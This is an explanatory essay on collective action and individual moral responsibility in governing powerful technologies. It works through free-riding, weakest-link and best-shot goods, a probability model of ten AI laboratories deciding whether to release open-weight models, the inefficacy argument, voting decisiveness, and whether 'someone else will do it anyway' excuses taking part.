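# Individual Choice and Collective Action in Governing Powerful Technologies

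## How outcomes depend on one decision or on many

Economists and political scientists use the theory of collective action to study outcomes that several people, companies or states produce together. It is relevant to powerful technologies because they seldom stay with one owner. Several states can enrich uranium, many laboratories can assemble a virus from published sequences, and a few companies can train the most capable AI models. Anyone in such a field who is considering holding back has to ask how much that would change.

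Suppose ten laboratories have each trained an AI model that would help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and each must decide whether to release its model. The directors of one laboratory believe release would be a mistake, but they wonder whether holding back makes any difference when nine other laboratories face the same choice. That depends on how the ten decisions combine to produce the outcome, and on how much one laboratory's decision affects the others.

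Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. A developer can release a model with open weights, which means that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer can no longer recall them. A developer can also release a model through hosted access, where the parameters stay on its own computers and users send requests over the internet. It can then refuse a request, close an account or shut the service down. In the example of the ten laboratories, release means open weights, because nobody can undo it.

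### Collective action problems and free-riding

Here, an actor is the person, company or state whose decision is being judged. In a collective action problem, each actor does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the best-known example. A herdsman on a shared pasture keeps all the gain from adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so every herdsman adds animals until the pasture fails.

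The economist Mancur Olson stated the problem in general terms in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all of them are rational and would gain, contrary to what many political scientists of his day assumed. His reason was that common aims are public goods, which he defined as goods that nobody can feasibly keep from the other members of a group once any member has them. People who pay nothing for national defence, for example, enjoy it as much as those who pay, so each person has a reason to free-ride by letting the others pay. Olson concluded that a large group will not supply such a good unless someone coerces its members or offers them a separate reward for contributing. As evidence, he pointed out that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions,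 despite the force of patriotism.

The same incentive exists among AI companies. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a company benefits when its competitors improve their security, but would rather not pay to improve its own. How closely AI safety resembles other public goods is less settled. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a research question and looks to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons.

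Olson's conclusion is too strong as a description of how people behave. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) write in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. One explanation they offer is that the theory usually treats the supply of a public good as the sum of individual contributions, when contributions often combine in other ways.

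### Four ways in which decisions combine

Write *x*ᵢ for the contribution of actor *i*, and *X* for the outcome that everyone shares.

In a summation outcome, *X* is the total of all the *x*ᵢ. One example is emissions of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), notes that it makes no difference where these emissions are reduced. Each country usually has some reason to cut emissions on its own, because the first cuts cost almost nothing. But it stops too early, because it weighs the cost against only its own benefit.

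A threshold outcome changes only when the total passes a set level. Large scientific machines are close to this type, because half the money for an experimental fusion reactor does not buy half the results. Barrett's chapter gives a simple condition for such all-or-nothing goods. Let *C* be the cost of the project and *B*₁ the benefit to the country that gains most. If *B*₁ is greater than *C*, that country may well build it alone. If *C* is greater than *B*₁ but smaller than the combined benefits to all countries, the project is worth having, but no country will pay for it alone. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the fusion reactor ITER are probably examples of this second case, and groups of states agreed to share the cost of each.

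Best-shot outcomes depend on the largest single contribution, so *X* = max *x*ᵢ. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine. The March of Dimes, a private American foundation, funded the research behind both the Salk and Sabin vaccines, which health services around the world came to use. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, cites its example of satellite navigation. One state builds the system, and people in every country can use it to navigate.

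The opposite of this is the weakest-link outcome, *X* = min *x*ᵢ, where the smallest contribution determines the result. Barrett puts defence against a deliberately released pathogen in this category, because a release in any one country leaves all the others vulnerable. Disease eradication also belongs here, since it fails if a single country fails. The campaign against smallpox cost about $100 million beyond the ordinary cost of controlling the disease, and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. It nearly failed because some poor countries, even if willing, lacked the means to eliminate the disease within their borders, and governments gave little beyond the contributions that the World Health Assembly required of them.

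Many situations fall between these types. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight before adding them up. If every weight is one, the result is summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, the result is the weakest-link case. Weights that fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest describe the intermediate cases, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

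If each actor can only act or not act, and at least *k* of *n* actors must act before anything happens, then *k* = 1 is the best-shot case and *k* = *n* is the weakest-link case. Any value in between is an ordinary threshold.

### Release and restraint

Releasing a dangerous model is a best-shot outcome, where "best" means only the largest contribution and the result may be a disaster. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if laboratory *i* releases the model and 0 if it does not. A release by any one of the ten laboratories makes max *x*ᵢ equal to 1 and gives the world the model, and further releases of much the same model add little. Keeping the model back is a weakest-link outcome because it requires all ten laboratories to hold back, which no laboratory can ensure alone. The two descriptions are equivalent, since 1 − max *x*ᵢ = min (1 − *x*ᵢ).

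Restraint over a dangerous model differs from restraint over pollution. The economist Vilfredo Pareto gave an early general statement of the free-rider problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reproduces. He wrote that everyone gains if all refrain from some act, but that if one person does it anyway, the loss to the community is very slight. This is true of one extra car on the road, but the first actor to release a dangerous model's weights causes nearly all of the loss.

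Cooperation might be easier for a weakest-link good, because an actor that contributes nothing leaves itself nothing to enjoy and so cannot free-ride in the usual way. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, free-riding was least common when the smallest contribution decided the result and most common when the largest did. But a laboratory that does not cooperate may also gain customers or prestige, and experiments on contributions to a shared pot do not show how people behave when such private rewards are large.

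Barrett's analysis of disease eradication suggests distinguishing the cases by looking at the last actor. If the last country with a disease would be better off eliminating it once every other country has, countries mainly need assurance that the others will act. If it would not be better off, they face a collective action problem that assurance alone will not solve. For the ten laboratories, the corresponding test is whether the tenth would still want to release its model if it were certain that the other nine would not release theirs. A race for profit or military advantage makes it more likely that the tenth would.

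Weak security can also lead to a release that no director chose. A thief who copies the parameters from one badly guarded laboratory and posts them online undoes the restraint of all ten. Similarly, Grey and Segerie argue that strong security at one company gives limited protection if its competitors deploy systems that attackers can exploit.

### The arithmetic of ten laboratories

If each of ten laboratories has a 5% chance of releasing its model over some period, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 59.9%. The chance that at least one releases its model is therefore 40.1%.

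If one of the ten laboratories rules out release, the chance that at least one laboratory releases falls to 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37.0%. If all ten instead halve their individual chance of release from 5% to 2.5%, it falls to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22.4%.

| What the laboratories do | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| All ten stay at 5% | 40.1% |
| One goes to 2.5%, nine stay at 5% | 38.6% |
| One rules release out, nine stay at 5% | 37.0% |
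| Five rule release out, five stay at 5% | 22.6% |
| All ten go to 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Nine rule release out, one stays at 5% | 5.0% |

The laboratory that rules out release lowers the risk by 3.15 percentage points before rounding, which is its own 5% chance of releasing multiplied by the 63.0% chance that none of the other nine does. This is the chance that its release would have been decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it, given what everyone else did. The other 1.85 of its 5 points make no difference to the total, because in those cases another laboratory releases a model anyway.

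The importance of a 3.15-point reduction depends on how much harm a release would do. If a release would kill a thousand people, the laboratory's decision prevents about 32 deaths on average, but more than nine-tenths of the original risk remains.

One laboratory's restraint also lowers the risk more when the others are restrained. If each of the other nine had a 20% chance of releasing, the same decision would lower the risk by only 0.67 points, compared with 3.98 points if each had a 2.5% chance. For this reason, the risk falls by 17.8 points if all ten laboratories halve their chances together, but the reductions from each halving its chance alone, while the other nine stay at 5%, add up to only 15.8 points.

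### When the decisions are not independent

All of these figures assume that the laboratories decide independently, which is unlikely in practice. Their staff read the same research and often move between laboratories, so they may well reach the same conclusion at the same time. At one extreme, all ten release together or not at all. The overall risk is then 5% rather than 40.1%, and one laboratory's restraint does not reduce it, because whenever that laboratory would have released its model, the other nine release theirs. At the other extreme, no two laboratories would ever release in the same circumstances. The risk is then 50%, and each laboratory that rules out release lowers it by 5 percentage points. A 5% chance for each laboratory could therefore mean an overall risk anywhere from 5% to 50%. The laboratories may also disagree about how dangerous the model is, in which case the most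 optimistic of them decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

One laboratory's choice may also change what the others choose. Suppose one laboratory announces that it will not release its model, and the other nine become more cautious, so that their chances fall from 5% to 4%. The overall risk drops to 30.7%, a reduction about three times as large as the laboratory would have achieved by holding back silently. If the other nine instead see an opening in the market and their chances rise to 6%, the overall risk is 42.7%, higher than if the laboratory had not held back. The benefit of its restraint disappears once the others' chances rise above about 5.5%.

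Both reactions have precedents among states. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes how countries that cut their pollution raise costs for their own industry, so some of the production and its pollution move elsewhere. It also says that joining a treaty is "rarely an independent decision". After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Australia also stayed out, and Canada joined only after some hesitation.

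Olson considered the argument that a member of a group should keep contributing because others will stop if he stops, and rejected it for large groups. When one firm among thousands raises its output, nobody notices the effect on the price, so nobody changes plans because of it. He did not extend this to small groups, where he expected some voluntary cooperation, though usually less than would be best for the group. Ten laboratories are a small group, and they watch one another closely. Their directors therefore cannot work out the value of restraint from their own 5% chance alone. If one laboratory's restraint raises the chance at each of the other nine by about half a percentage point, the benefit disappears, and if it lowers their chances by the same amount, the benefit roughly doubles.

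## Whether one contribution among many makes a difference

Each of the ten laboratories controls a noticeable part of the total risk, but most people who deal with a powerful technology control far less. An engineer may be one of thousands on a project, and a subscriber one of millions. Either may suspect that the outcome will be the same whatever they do.

### The argument from inefficacy

Philosophers call this reasoning the argument from inefficacy. Applied to a harm that many people cause together, it runs as follows:

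1. The harm will occur, and will be just as bad, whether or not I contribute to it.
2. My contribution therefore has no bad effects.
3. An act without bad effects is not wrong because of its effects.
4. So the effects of contributing give me no reason to refrain.

The argument challenges only reasons that depend on an act's consequences. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, notes that a person who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the victim would have suffered just as much otherwise. The argument is most troubling for consequentialists, who hold that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. They want to condemn pollution because of its results, yet no single polluter seems to change those results.

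Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions and found none that he could defend. His best-known example is driving a car that burns a lot of petrol, just for fun. He accepts that it is morally better not to waste petrol and that people might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving, and denies only that the individual driver is obliged to stay at home.

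The philosopher Jonathan Glover had argued against this reasoning thirty years earlier. Glover (1975) separated the claim that someone else will do it anyway from other arguments that one person's act is insignificant. To argue that no contribution is too small to count, he described a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each eating one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. According to *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, Glover concluded that each act counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm, not zero. He called this the Principle of Divisibility.

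Derek Parfit developed the subject in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He warned against ignoring very small chances, very small effects on large numbers of people, and effects that nobody can perceive. He also thought that an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. But he rejected the simplest remedy of dividing the total result equally among everyone who took part.

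Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives an example in Parfit's style in which five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person should join the rescue even when she could instead save someone else who will otherwise die. That is clearly wrong, because her joining saves nobody. The bandits are different, because each removes a hundred beans that the villagers would otherwise have eaten.

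### A small chance of a large effect

Kagan's own reply to the argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised and killed. The result is the same for a crate of any size *T*, because the shopper then has a 1 in *T* chance of adding *T* chickens to the order.

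Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on how many people buy chickens in total, not on being the twenty-fifth customer. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates. He would have ordered two if only 66 had bought them, so none of the 67 makes a difference, not even the fiftieth. If exactly 75 people buy chickens, he orders three crates, and all 75 make a difference, since he would have ordered only two if any one of them had stayed away.

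In a passage that Budolfson quotes, the philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the general reason why this works. Let *f*(*k*) be the harm when *k* people act. The harm that *n* people add is *f*(*n*) − *f*(0). This is the sum of *n* steps, *f*(*k*) − *f*(*k* − 1), each of which is the difference that one more person makes, so the average step is the added harm divided by *n*. A person who is equally likely to be at any step should expect to cause this average harm.

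The same sum shows that if the total is not zero, at least one step is not zero. Kagan makes a similar point about a case adapted from Parfit, in which a thousand people each control a switch that slightly raises the electric current through a victim. Supposedly the victim can never feel the difference one switch makes, although all thousand together put him in agony. Kagan argues that this is impossible, because the victim would say he is not in pain with every switch off and that he is in pain with every switch on, so his answer must change at some switch.

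### Buffers

Kagan's reply depends on the shopper having no special information about how many chickens others will buy. He accepts that someone who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens could buy one without any expected harm, but he treats such knowledge as rare. Budolfson thinks people often know enough to put their chance of making a difference far below the average.

He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells the unsold ones to a neighbour as fuel. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. The expected effect of a purchase would equal the average effect only if a customer had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts. But Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 every month for many years. The chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy a shirt this month is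 close to zero, so the expected effect of buying one is also close to zero.

Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar slack. Shops and wholesalers reliably hold some meat that they will never sell as food, and some ranchers raise as many cattle as their land or budget can support, regardless of small price changes. He says the same about switching off the lights at home, which lowers demand on the grid too little for a power station to respond. In his view, the size of a buffer matters less than how sure people can be that it is there.

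This shows that the average effect does not apply automatically, but a buffer alone does not determine whether one purchase makes a difference. Kagan's butcher also has a buffer, because he reorders when five chickens are left, yet each sale still brings the next order closer. Richard disposes of his surplus every month, so nothing carries over and a sale does not bring the next order closer. Whether a real supply chain is more like the butcher's or Richard's has to be established empirically for each product.

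Richard Yetter Chappell raises a different doubt about the buffers in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). If a buffer is so large that one person cannot expect to get past it, all the people willing to change their behaviour may be unable to get past it together. The group then has no more reason to act than the individual. Chappell concludes that the strongest arguments for individual inaction are equally arguments for collective inaction, so there is no puzzle about how a group ought to act when none of its members has a reason to.

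### One employee among a thousand colleagues

Suppose a company plans to sell a surveillance tool but will drop the plan if at least 501 of its 1,001 employees object. One employee's objection changes the outcome only if exactly 500 of her 1,000 colleagues object. If fewer do, the company will go ahead even if she objects, and if more do, it will drop the plan even if she doesn't.

If each colleague objects with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is

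C(1000, 500) × *p*⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰,

where C(1000, 500) is the number of ways to choose 500 people from 1,000. When *p* is 0.5, the result is about 2.5%. When *p* is 0.4, it is about 3 in 100 billion, more than 700 million times smaller.

The difference comes from the distance to the threshold. At 0.4, the employee should expect about 400 objections. The actual number will usually be within one standard deviation (about 15) of that, and almost never more than 50 away. 500 objections would be more than six standard deviations away.

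Suppose dropping the plan would spare 1,000 people a serious injury. At a probability of 0.5, her objection prevents 25 injuries on average, and at 0.4 it prevents practically none. Dividing the 1,000 injuries equally among the 1,001 staff would credit each person with preventing about one, which is far too low at 0.5 and far too high at 0.4.

But her chance of being decisive is 3 in 100 billion only if she knows that *p* is exactly 0.4, which she could hardly know. If she thinks *p* could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, her best guess is still 0.4, but her chance rises to 0.25%.

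| What the employee believes about her colleagues | Chance that exactly 500 object |
|---|---|
| Each objects with probability 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Each objects with probability 0.48 | 1.1% |
| Each objects with probability 0.45 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Each objects with probability 0.4 | 3 in 100 billion |
| All have the same probability, somewhere from 0.35 to 0.45 | 1 in 130,000 |
| All have the same probability, somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25% |
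| Every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely | 0.1% |

The last row is Kagan's case. An employee who knows nothing about her colleagues has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being decisive, so her expected effect is exactly the average effect. Budolfson's objection applies to the row for 0.4, where she knows a great deal about her colleagues and all of it indicates that they are far from the threshold.

Uncertainty about the threshold has much the same effect as uncertainty about colleagues. Few companies announce how many objections would change a decision. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 401 to 600, and each colleague objects with probability 0.4, the employee's chance of being decisive is again about a quarter of one per cent.

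### When colleagues move together

Like the ten laboratories, colleagues are unlikely to decide independently. Suppose a newspaper is about to report on the surveillance tool, and the report is equally likely to be damning or mild. Each colleague will object with probability 0.6 if it is damning and 0.4 if it is mild. Before the report appears, each colleague still has a 50% chance of objecting, but the employee's chance of being decisive falls from 2.5% to about 3 in 100 billion, because the number who object will be close to 600 or close to 400, and hardly ever 500.

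Correlation can also raise the chance that she is decisive. If the two reports would lead to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, she is decisive about 1.3% of the time, even though the average probability is 0.4. Shared influences spread the possible totals over a wider range. This makes a total of exactly 500 less likely if it was otherwise the most probable result, and more likely if it was far from the expected total.

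Elections provide evidence about which assumption fits large groups. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) examines the common assumption that each voter in effect tosses a fair coin. Under that assumption, the chance that one vote among *n* is decisive is about 0.8/√*n*, which gives the 2.5% chance for a thousand colleagues. The assumption also implies that elections would be much closer, in percentage terms, in large states than in small ones.

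Gelman and colleagues found that elections with more voters were only slightly closer, both in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and in several other kinds of election in the United States and Europe. They attribute this to local, regional and national swings that move many voters at once. When they removed the national swings from the presidential data and shuffled the congressional districts at random among the states, the results almost exactly matched the pattern expected if voters chose independently. They conclude that in real elections the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Each member of a group a hundred times larger therefore has about a hundredth of the chance, rather than the tenth they would have if everyone chose independently.

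### One vote in a presidential election

An American president needs a majority in the Electoral College, where nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins that state. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) calculated the chance that a single voter would decide the 2008 election. They multiplied the probability that the voter's state would be necessary for an Electoral College win by the probability that, if it were necessary, the vote in that state would be tied.

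Researchers estimated a voter's chance of being decisive from 10,000 simulated elections, based on state forecasts made a week before polling day. They first counted how often the other states left the result within reach of the voter's own state. Within those simulations, they used the variation in the state's margin to estimate the probability that it would be exactly zero. Multiplying the two probabilities gave an average voter about a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

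Kremp, who ran a public forecast of the 2016 election, repeated the calculation for that year. California's electoral votes had a 61% chance of being critical and New Hampshire's only 4%. But a tie in California was so unlikely that a voter there had a 1 in 7 billion chance of deciding the election, compared with 1 in a million in New Hampshire.

Even such small chances can be worth something. If the better candidate would bring a benefit worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election has an expected value of $500. This assumes that the voter knows which candidate is better. If she has only a 60% chance of being right, the expected value falls to $100, because the 40% chance of doing harm cancels most of the benefit. An employee who objects to her company's plans should also account for the chance that she is wrong.

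Gelman (2016) answers the common objection that recounts and courts, rather than a single vote, would settle an almost tied election. He argues that one vote can trigger the recount or the lawsuit. One of his readers replied that fraud or hacking was much more likely than a single vote to decide the result. Gelman thought these possibilities would only slightly lower a 1 in a million chance, but he agreed that estimates near 1 in a billion were speculative. The same caution applies to the figure of 3 in 100 billion.

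### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky accepts that an act may make no difference to the outcome but denies that this makes it pointless. In a post for the series *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she describes a Hillary Clinton supporter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, without believing it will change the result. Nefsky thinks this voter has understood something important.

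As *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) describes her account, an act can make a causal contribution that is not superfluous even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Roughly, an act is not superfluous as long as the outcome might still fail to come about because too few people act. While the employee's colleagues are still deciding, the campaign against the surveillance tool could fail for lack of objections, so her objection helps, even if 620 people turn out to have objected. If 501 binding objections had already reached the company, hers would be superfluous.

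Many people think about taking part in a campaign this way, but the account has critics. Asker argues that it fails three conditions that Nefsky herself sets for a solution. Fanciullo also objects to it in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. If nobody ends up better off because the employee objected, it is hard to see what her help was for. It is also hard to say how much the help is worth, which she needs to know if objecting could lose her a promotion. Even a rough probability of being decisive gives her something to weigh against that risk.

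### Which decisions about technology have this form

Each person's work on a large project usually adds to a total. Suppose a project needs 2,000 years of work and employs 1,000 equally productive engineers, so that it takes two years. If one engineer leaves and the company does not replace her, the other 999 need about 17 and a half hours longer. Her work certainly makes a small difference, so the first premise of the inefficacy argument is false in this case. She may still conclude that a delay of 17 and a half hours is not worth giving up her job.

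Buying a product is more like Kagan's chickens. One subscription to an AI service has only a very small chance of changing how many data centres the company builds. However, subscribers usually pay the company directly, so no shops or wholesalers absorb the effect on its revenue. Katz argues that a purchase contributes causally to a wrong even when so many other people are buying that it makes no difference, though he recognises that the contribution may be very small.

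Signing a petition or an open letter resembles the staff example if its recipients respond to the number of names. The signer rarely knows how many names would be enough, so her chance of being decisive is higher than it would be if the threshold were known and far off. Her name may also persuade others to sign, which these calculations leave out.

One act is enough to make a secret public, as when a laboratory releases a model's weights, so publishing a secret differs from cases that depend on many contributions. A scientist who posts the recipe for a dangerous virus cannot claim that the contribution was too small to matter, and can only argue that someone else would have published it anyway.

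## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

The scientist who posts the recipe for a dangerous virus might defend herself by saying that she was replaceable, because a rival would have posted it within the year. Replaceability is the chance that someone else would do the same thing if this actor did not, and it can be high even when one person's act has enormous effects. For any one of the ten laboratories, replaceability is 37%, the chance that at least one of the other nine releases its model.

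People with doubts about their work often reason as follows:

1. Somebody will build this technology whether or not I help.
2. If I refuse, the only difference will be who builds it.
3. The person who takes my place may be less careful than I am.
4. So I may take part, and perhaps I should.

The argument that someone else will do it anyway can support a duty to take part only if the replacement would be less careful. Companies rely on this premise when they say that a careful developer should stay in a race. Without it, the argument supports only the claim that taking part is permissible, since refusing would do no harm either.

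### Is the technology inevitable?

The best-known evidence for inevitability comes from discoveries that several scientists made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called these multiples in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), which would make a discovery made only once the exception that needs explaining.

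One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Other people made the same discoveries independently, though sometimes much later. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current now called Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published in 1827.

Merton had only 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested his idea on a much larger set of journal articles from 1900 to 2020 in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They found 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the older work it had built on. They treated those that shared the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries. They concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples, and that funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

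This is weaker evidence for replaceability than it may seem. Two papers can displace the same earlier paper without making the same discovery. Even when two groups do make the same discovery, they may not have worked independently. Li and colleagues suggest that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on DNA could have replaced James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen data from Franklin's laboratory.

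The study also found that the number of discoverers varies far more from problem to problem than Merton's mathematical model predicted. A few problems attract many successful researchers, while most attract few. A scientist working on a crowded problem is therefore much easier to replace than one working on a problem hardly anyone else is studying.

Merton himself limited the claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders support fewer scientists, he wrote, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable" for a while. He was warning against cutting research that looks like wasteful duplication, but the same would be true if scientists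 left a field because they thought it dangerous.

The belief that others will go ahead can also help make itself true. Suppose ten chemists are qualified for a post in a weapons laboratory, and each would accept it only because he expects that another would if he refused. Each is right about the others, yet the post would stay empty if all ten refused.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a broader claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture, that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He reasoned that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. He acknowledged that the conjecture could be false, because a possible technology might always be too difficult to develop, or people might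 simply never develop it.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't establish when a technology will arrive. Bostrom acknowledged that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force at the time. Someone deciding whether to join a project this year needs to know whether the technology would otherwise arrive next year or next century.

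Grace (2022) argued against inevitability in *Let's think about slowing down AI* by listing technologies that she judged valuable but that people have slowed or barely pursued because of safety or ethical concerns. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. She wrote that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

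Most of these cases involved laws, professional rules or widespread disapproval. They show that a valuable technology can stay undeveloped for decades, but not that one person's refusal would have held it back. In the case of human genetic modification, a scientist in China went ahead anyway and edited the genes of babies. He went to prison for it, and the practice has not become common. A medical practice needs clinics, trained staff and patients willing to pay before it can spread, whereas one person can release a virus recipe to everyone.

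Technological determinism is the view that nobody can stop an innovation once people start working on it. Its critics add that some of those who call a technology inevitable profit from its adoption. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) makes this point about AI companies. It also describes how American school districts began to ban phones after people had treated smartphones as a fact of life for years. The bans changed how people use an existing technology, so they are better evidence that people can limit a technology's use than that they could have prevented its invention.

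### Why replacement is usually partial

Even when someone else is sure to build the technology, that person is rarely an identical replacement for the one who refused. An employer normally offers a job to its preferred candidate first. If she declines, it has to search again and train someone who may work more slowly or cost more.

Some of the work may also go undone. When people withdraw from an occupation, employers have to pay a little more to attract others, and some decide that the work is no longer worth the cost. In a simple model of a labour market, each person who withdraws lowers total employment by

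*D* / (*D* + *S*),

where *D* is the percentage by which employers reduce hiring when pay rises by 1%, and *S* is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises. If *D* is 1 and *S* is 3, employment falls by a quarter of a post for each person who withdraws. If a company has a fixed number of posts and a long queue of equally good applicants, it falls by almost nothing.

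Exceptional people are harder to replace. Merton thought that other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many of them. If the leading researcher in a small field leaves, it may therefore take several people many years to do the work she would have done.

Someone with a following can also have effects that a replacement would not. The software designer Andy Matuschak worried that his ideas for reading tools built on AI models would speed up a field he already thought reckless. Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, recalled being told that he was "just not that important". He agreed that his direct effect was small. But his designs attract imitators, who attract investors, so he concluded that his work could do more harm than he had first thought.

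### Delay multiplied by harm

Suppose a technology kills *h* people a year from the day it comes into use until a fixed date, when a defence makes it harmless. If one person's refusal delays its arrival by *d* years and changes nothing else, the refusal prevents *d* × *h* deaths, even though the technology was bound to arrive.

The same formula applies to benefits. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930. If penicillin would have prevented one in ten of these deaths, and starting a year earlier would have brought it into use a year earlier, then a team that began in 1938 would have saved about 30,000 American lives, even if the 1939 effort was certain to succeed.

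Suppose a harmful technology causes *h* = 100 deaths a year, and the defence against it arrives 20 years after the technology could first have come into use. An engineer is considering whether to refuse to work on the technology.

| What happens if the engineer refuses | Deaths over 20 years | Change from taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else builds it | 0 | −2,000 |
| Someone builds an identical version six months later | 1,950 | −50 |
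| Someone builds a version six months later that is 10% less deadly | 1,755 | −245 |
| Someone builds a version six months later that is 10% more deadly | 2,145 | +145 |
| There is a 5% chance that nobody builds it, and otherwise an identical version arrives six months later | 1,852.5 | −147.5 |

The six-month delay alone prevents only 2.5% of the deaths, but that is still 50 people. The last row shows that a 5% chance of nobody else building the technology means 100 fewer deaths on average, twice the reduction from the delay.

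The quality of the replacement matters even more. If the replacement's version is just 2.6% more deadly, the extra deaths cancel the benefit of the delay, and if it is 2.6% less deadly, the benefit doubles. The engineer is unlikely to know her replacement well enough to tell which is true, and if she wants the job, she has a motive to believe that the replacement's version would be deadlier.

The calculation also assumes that the defence arrives on a fixed date. If nobody starts work on a defence until the technology appears, a six-month delay will postpone the defence by six months too, and the same number of people will die, only later. Delay saves lives in this example only if people can use the extra time to prepare.

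### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's work is putting the family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

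George objects to such weapons and says he cannot accept the post. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, seems to require George to accept, because his family would be better off and work on the weapons would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this answer was right, and objected even more to the idea that it was obviously right.

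Williams thought utilitarianism made people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this view, the zealous rival's research counts against George just as his own would. George's opposition to these weapons becomes one more preference for him to weigh, although it may be one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams argued that requiring George to set it aside whenever other preferences outweigh it is an attack on his integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions.

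Williams did not think integrity always outweighs results. In another of his cases, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, when all twenty will otherwise die. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he rejected the assumption that only the totals matter in either case.

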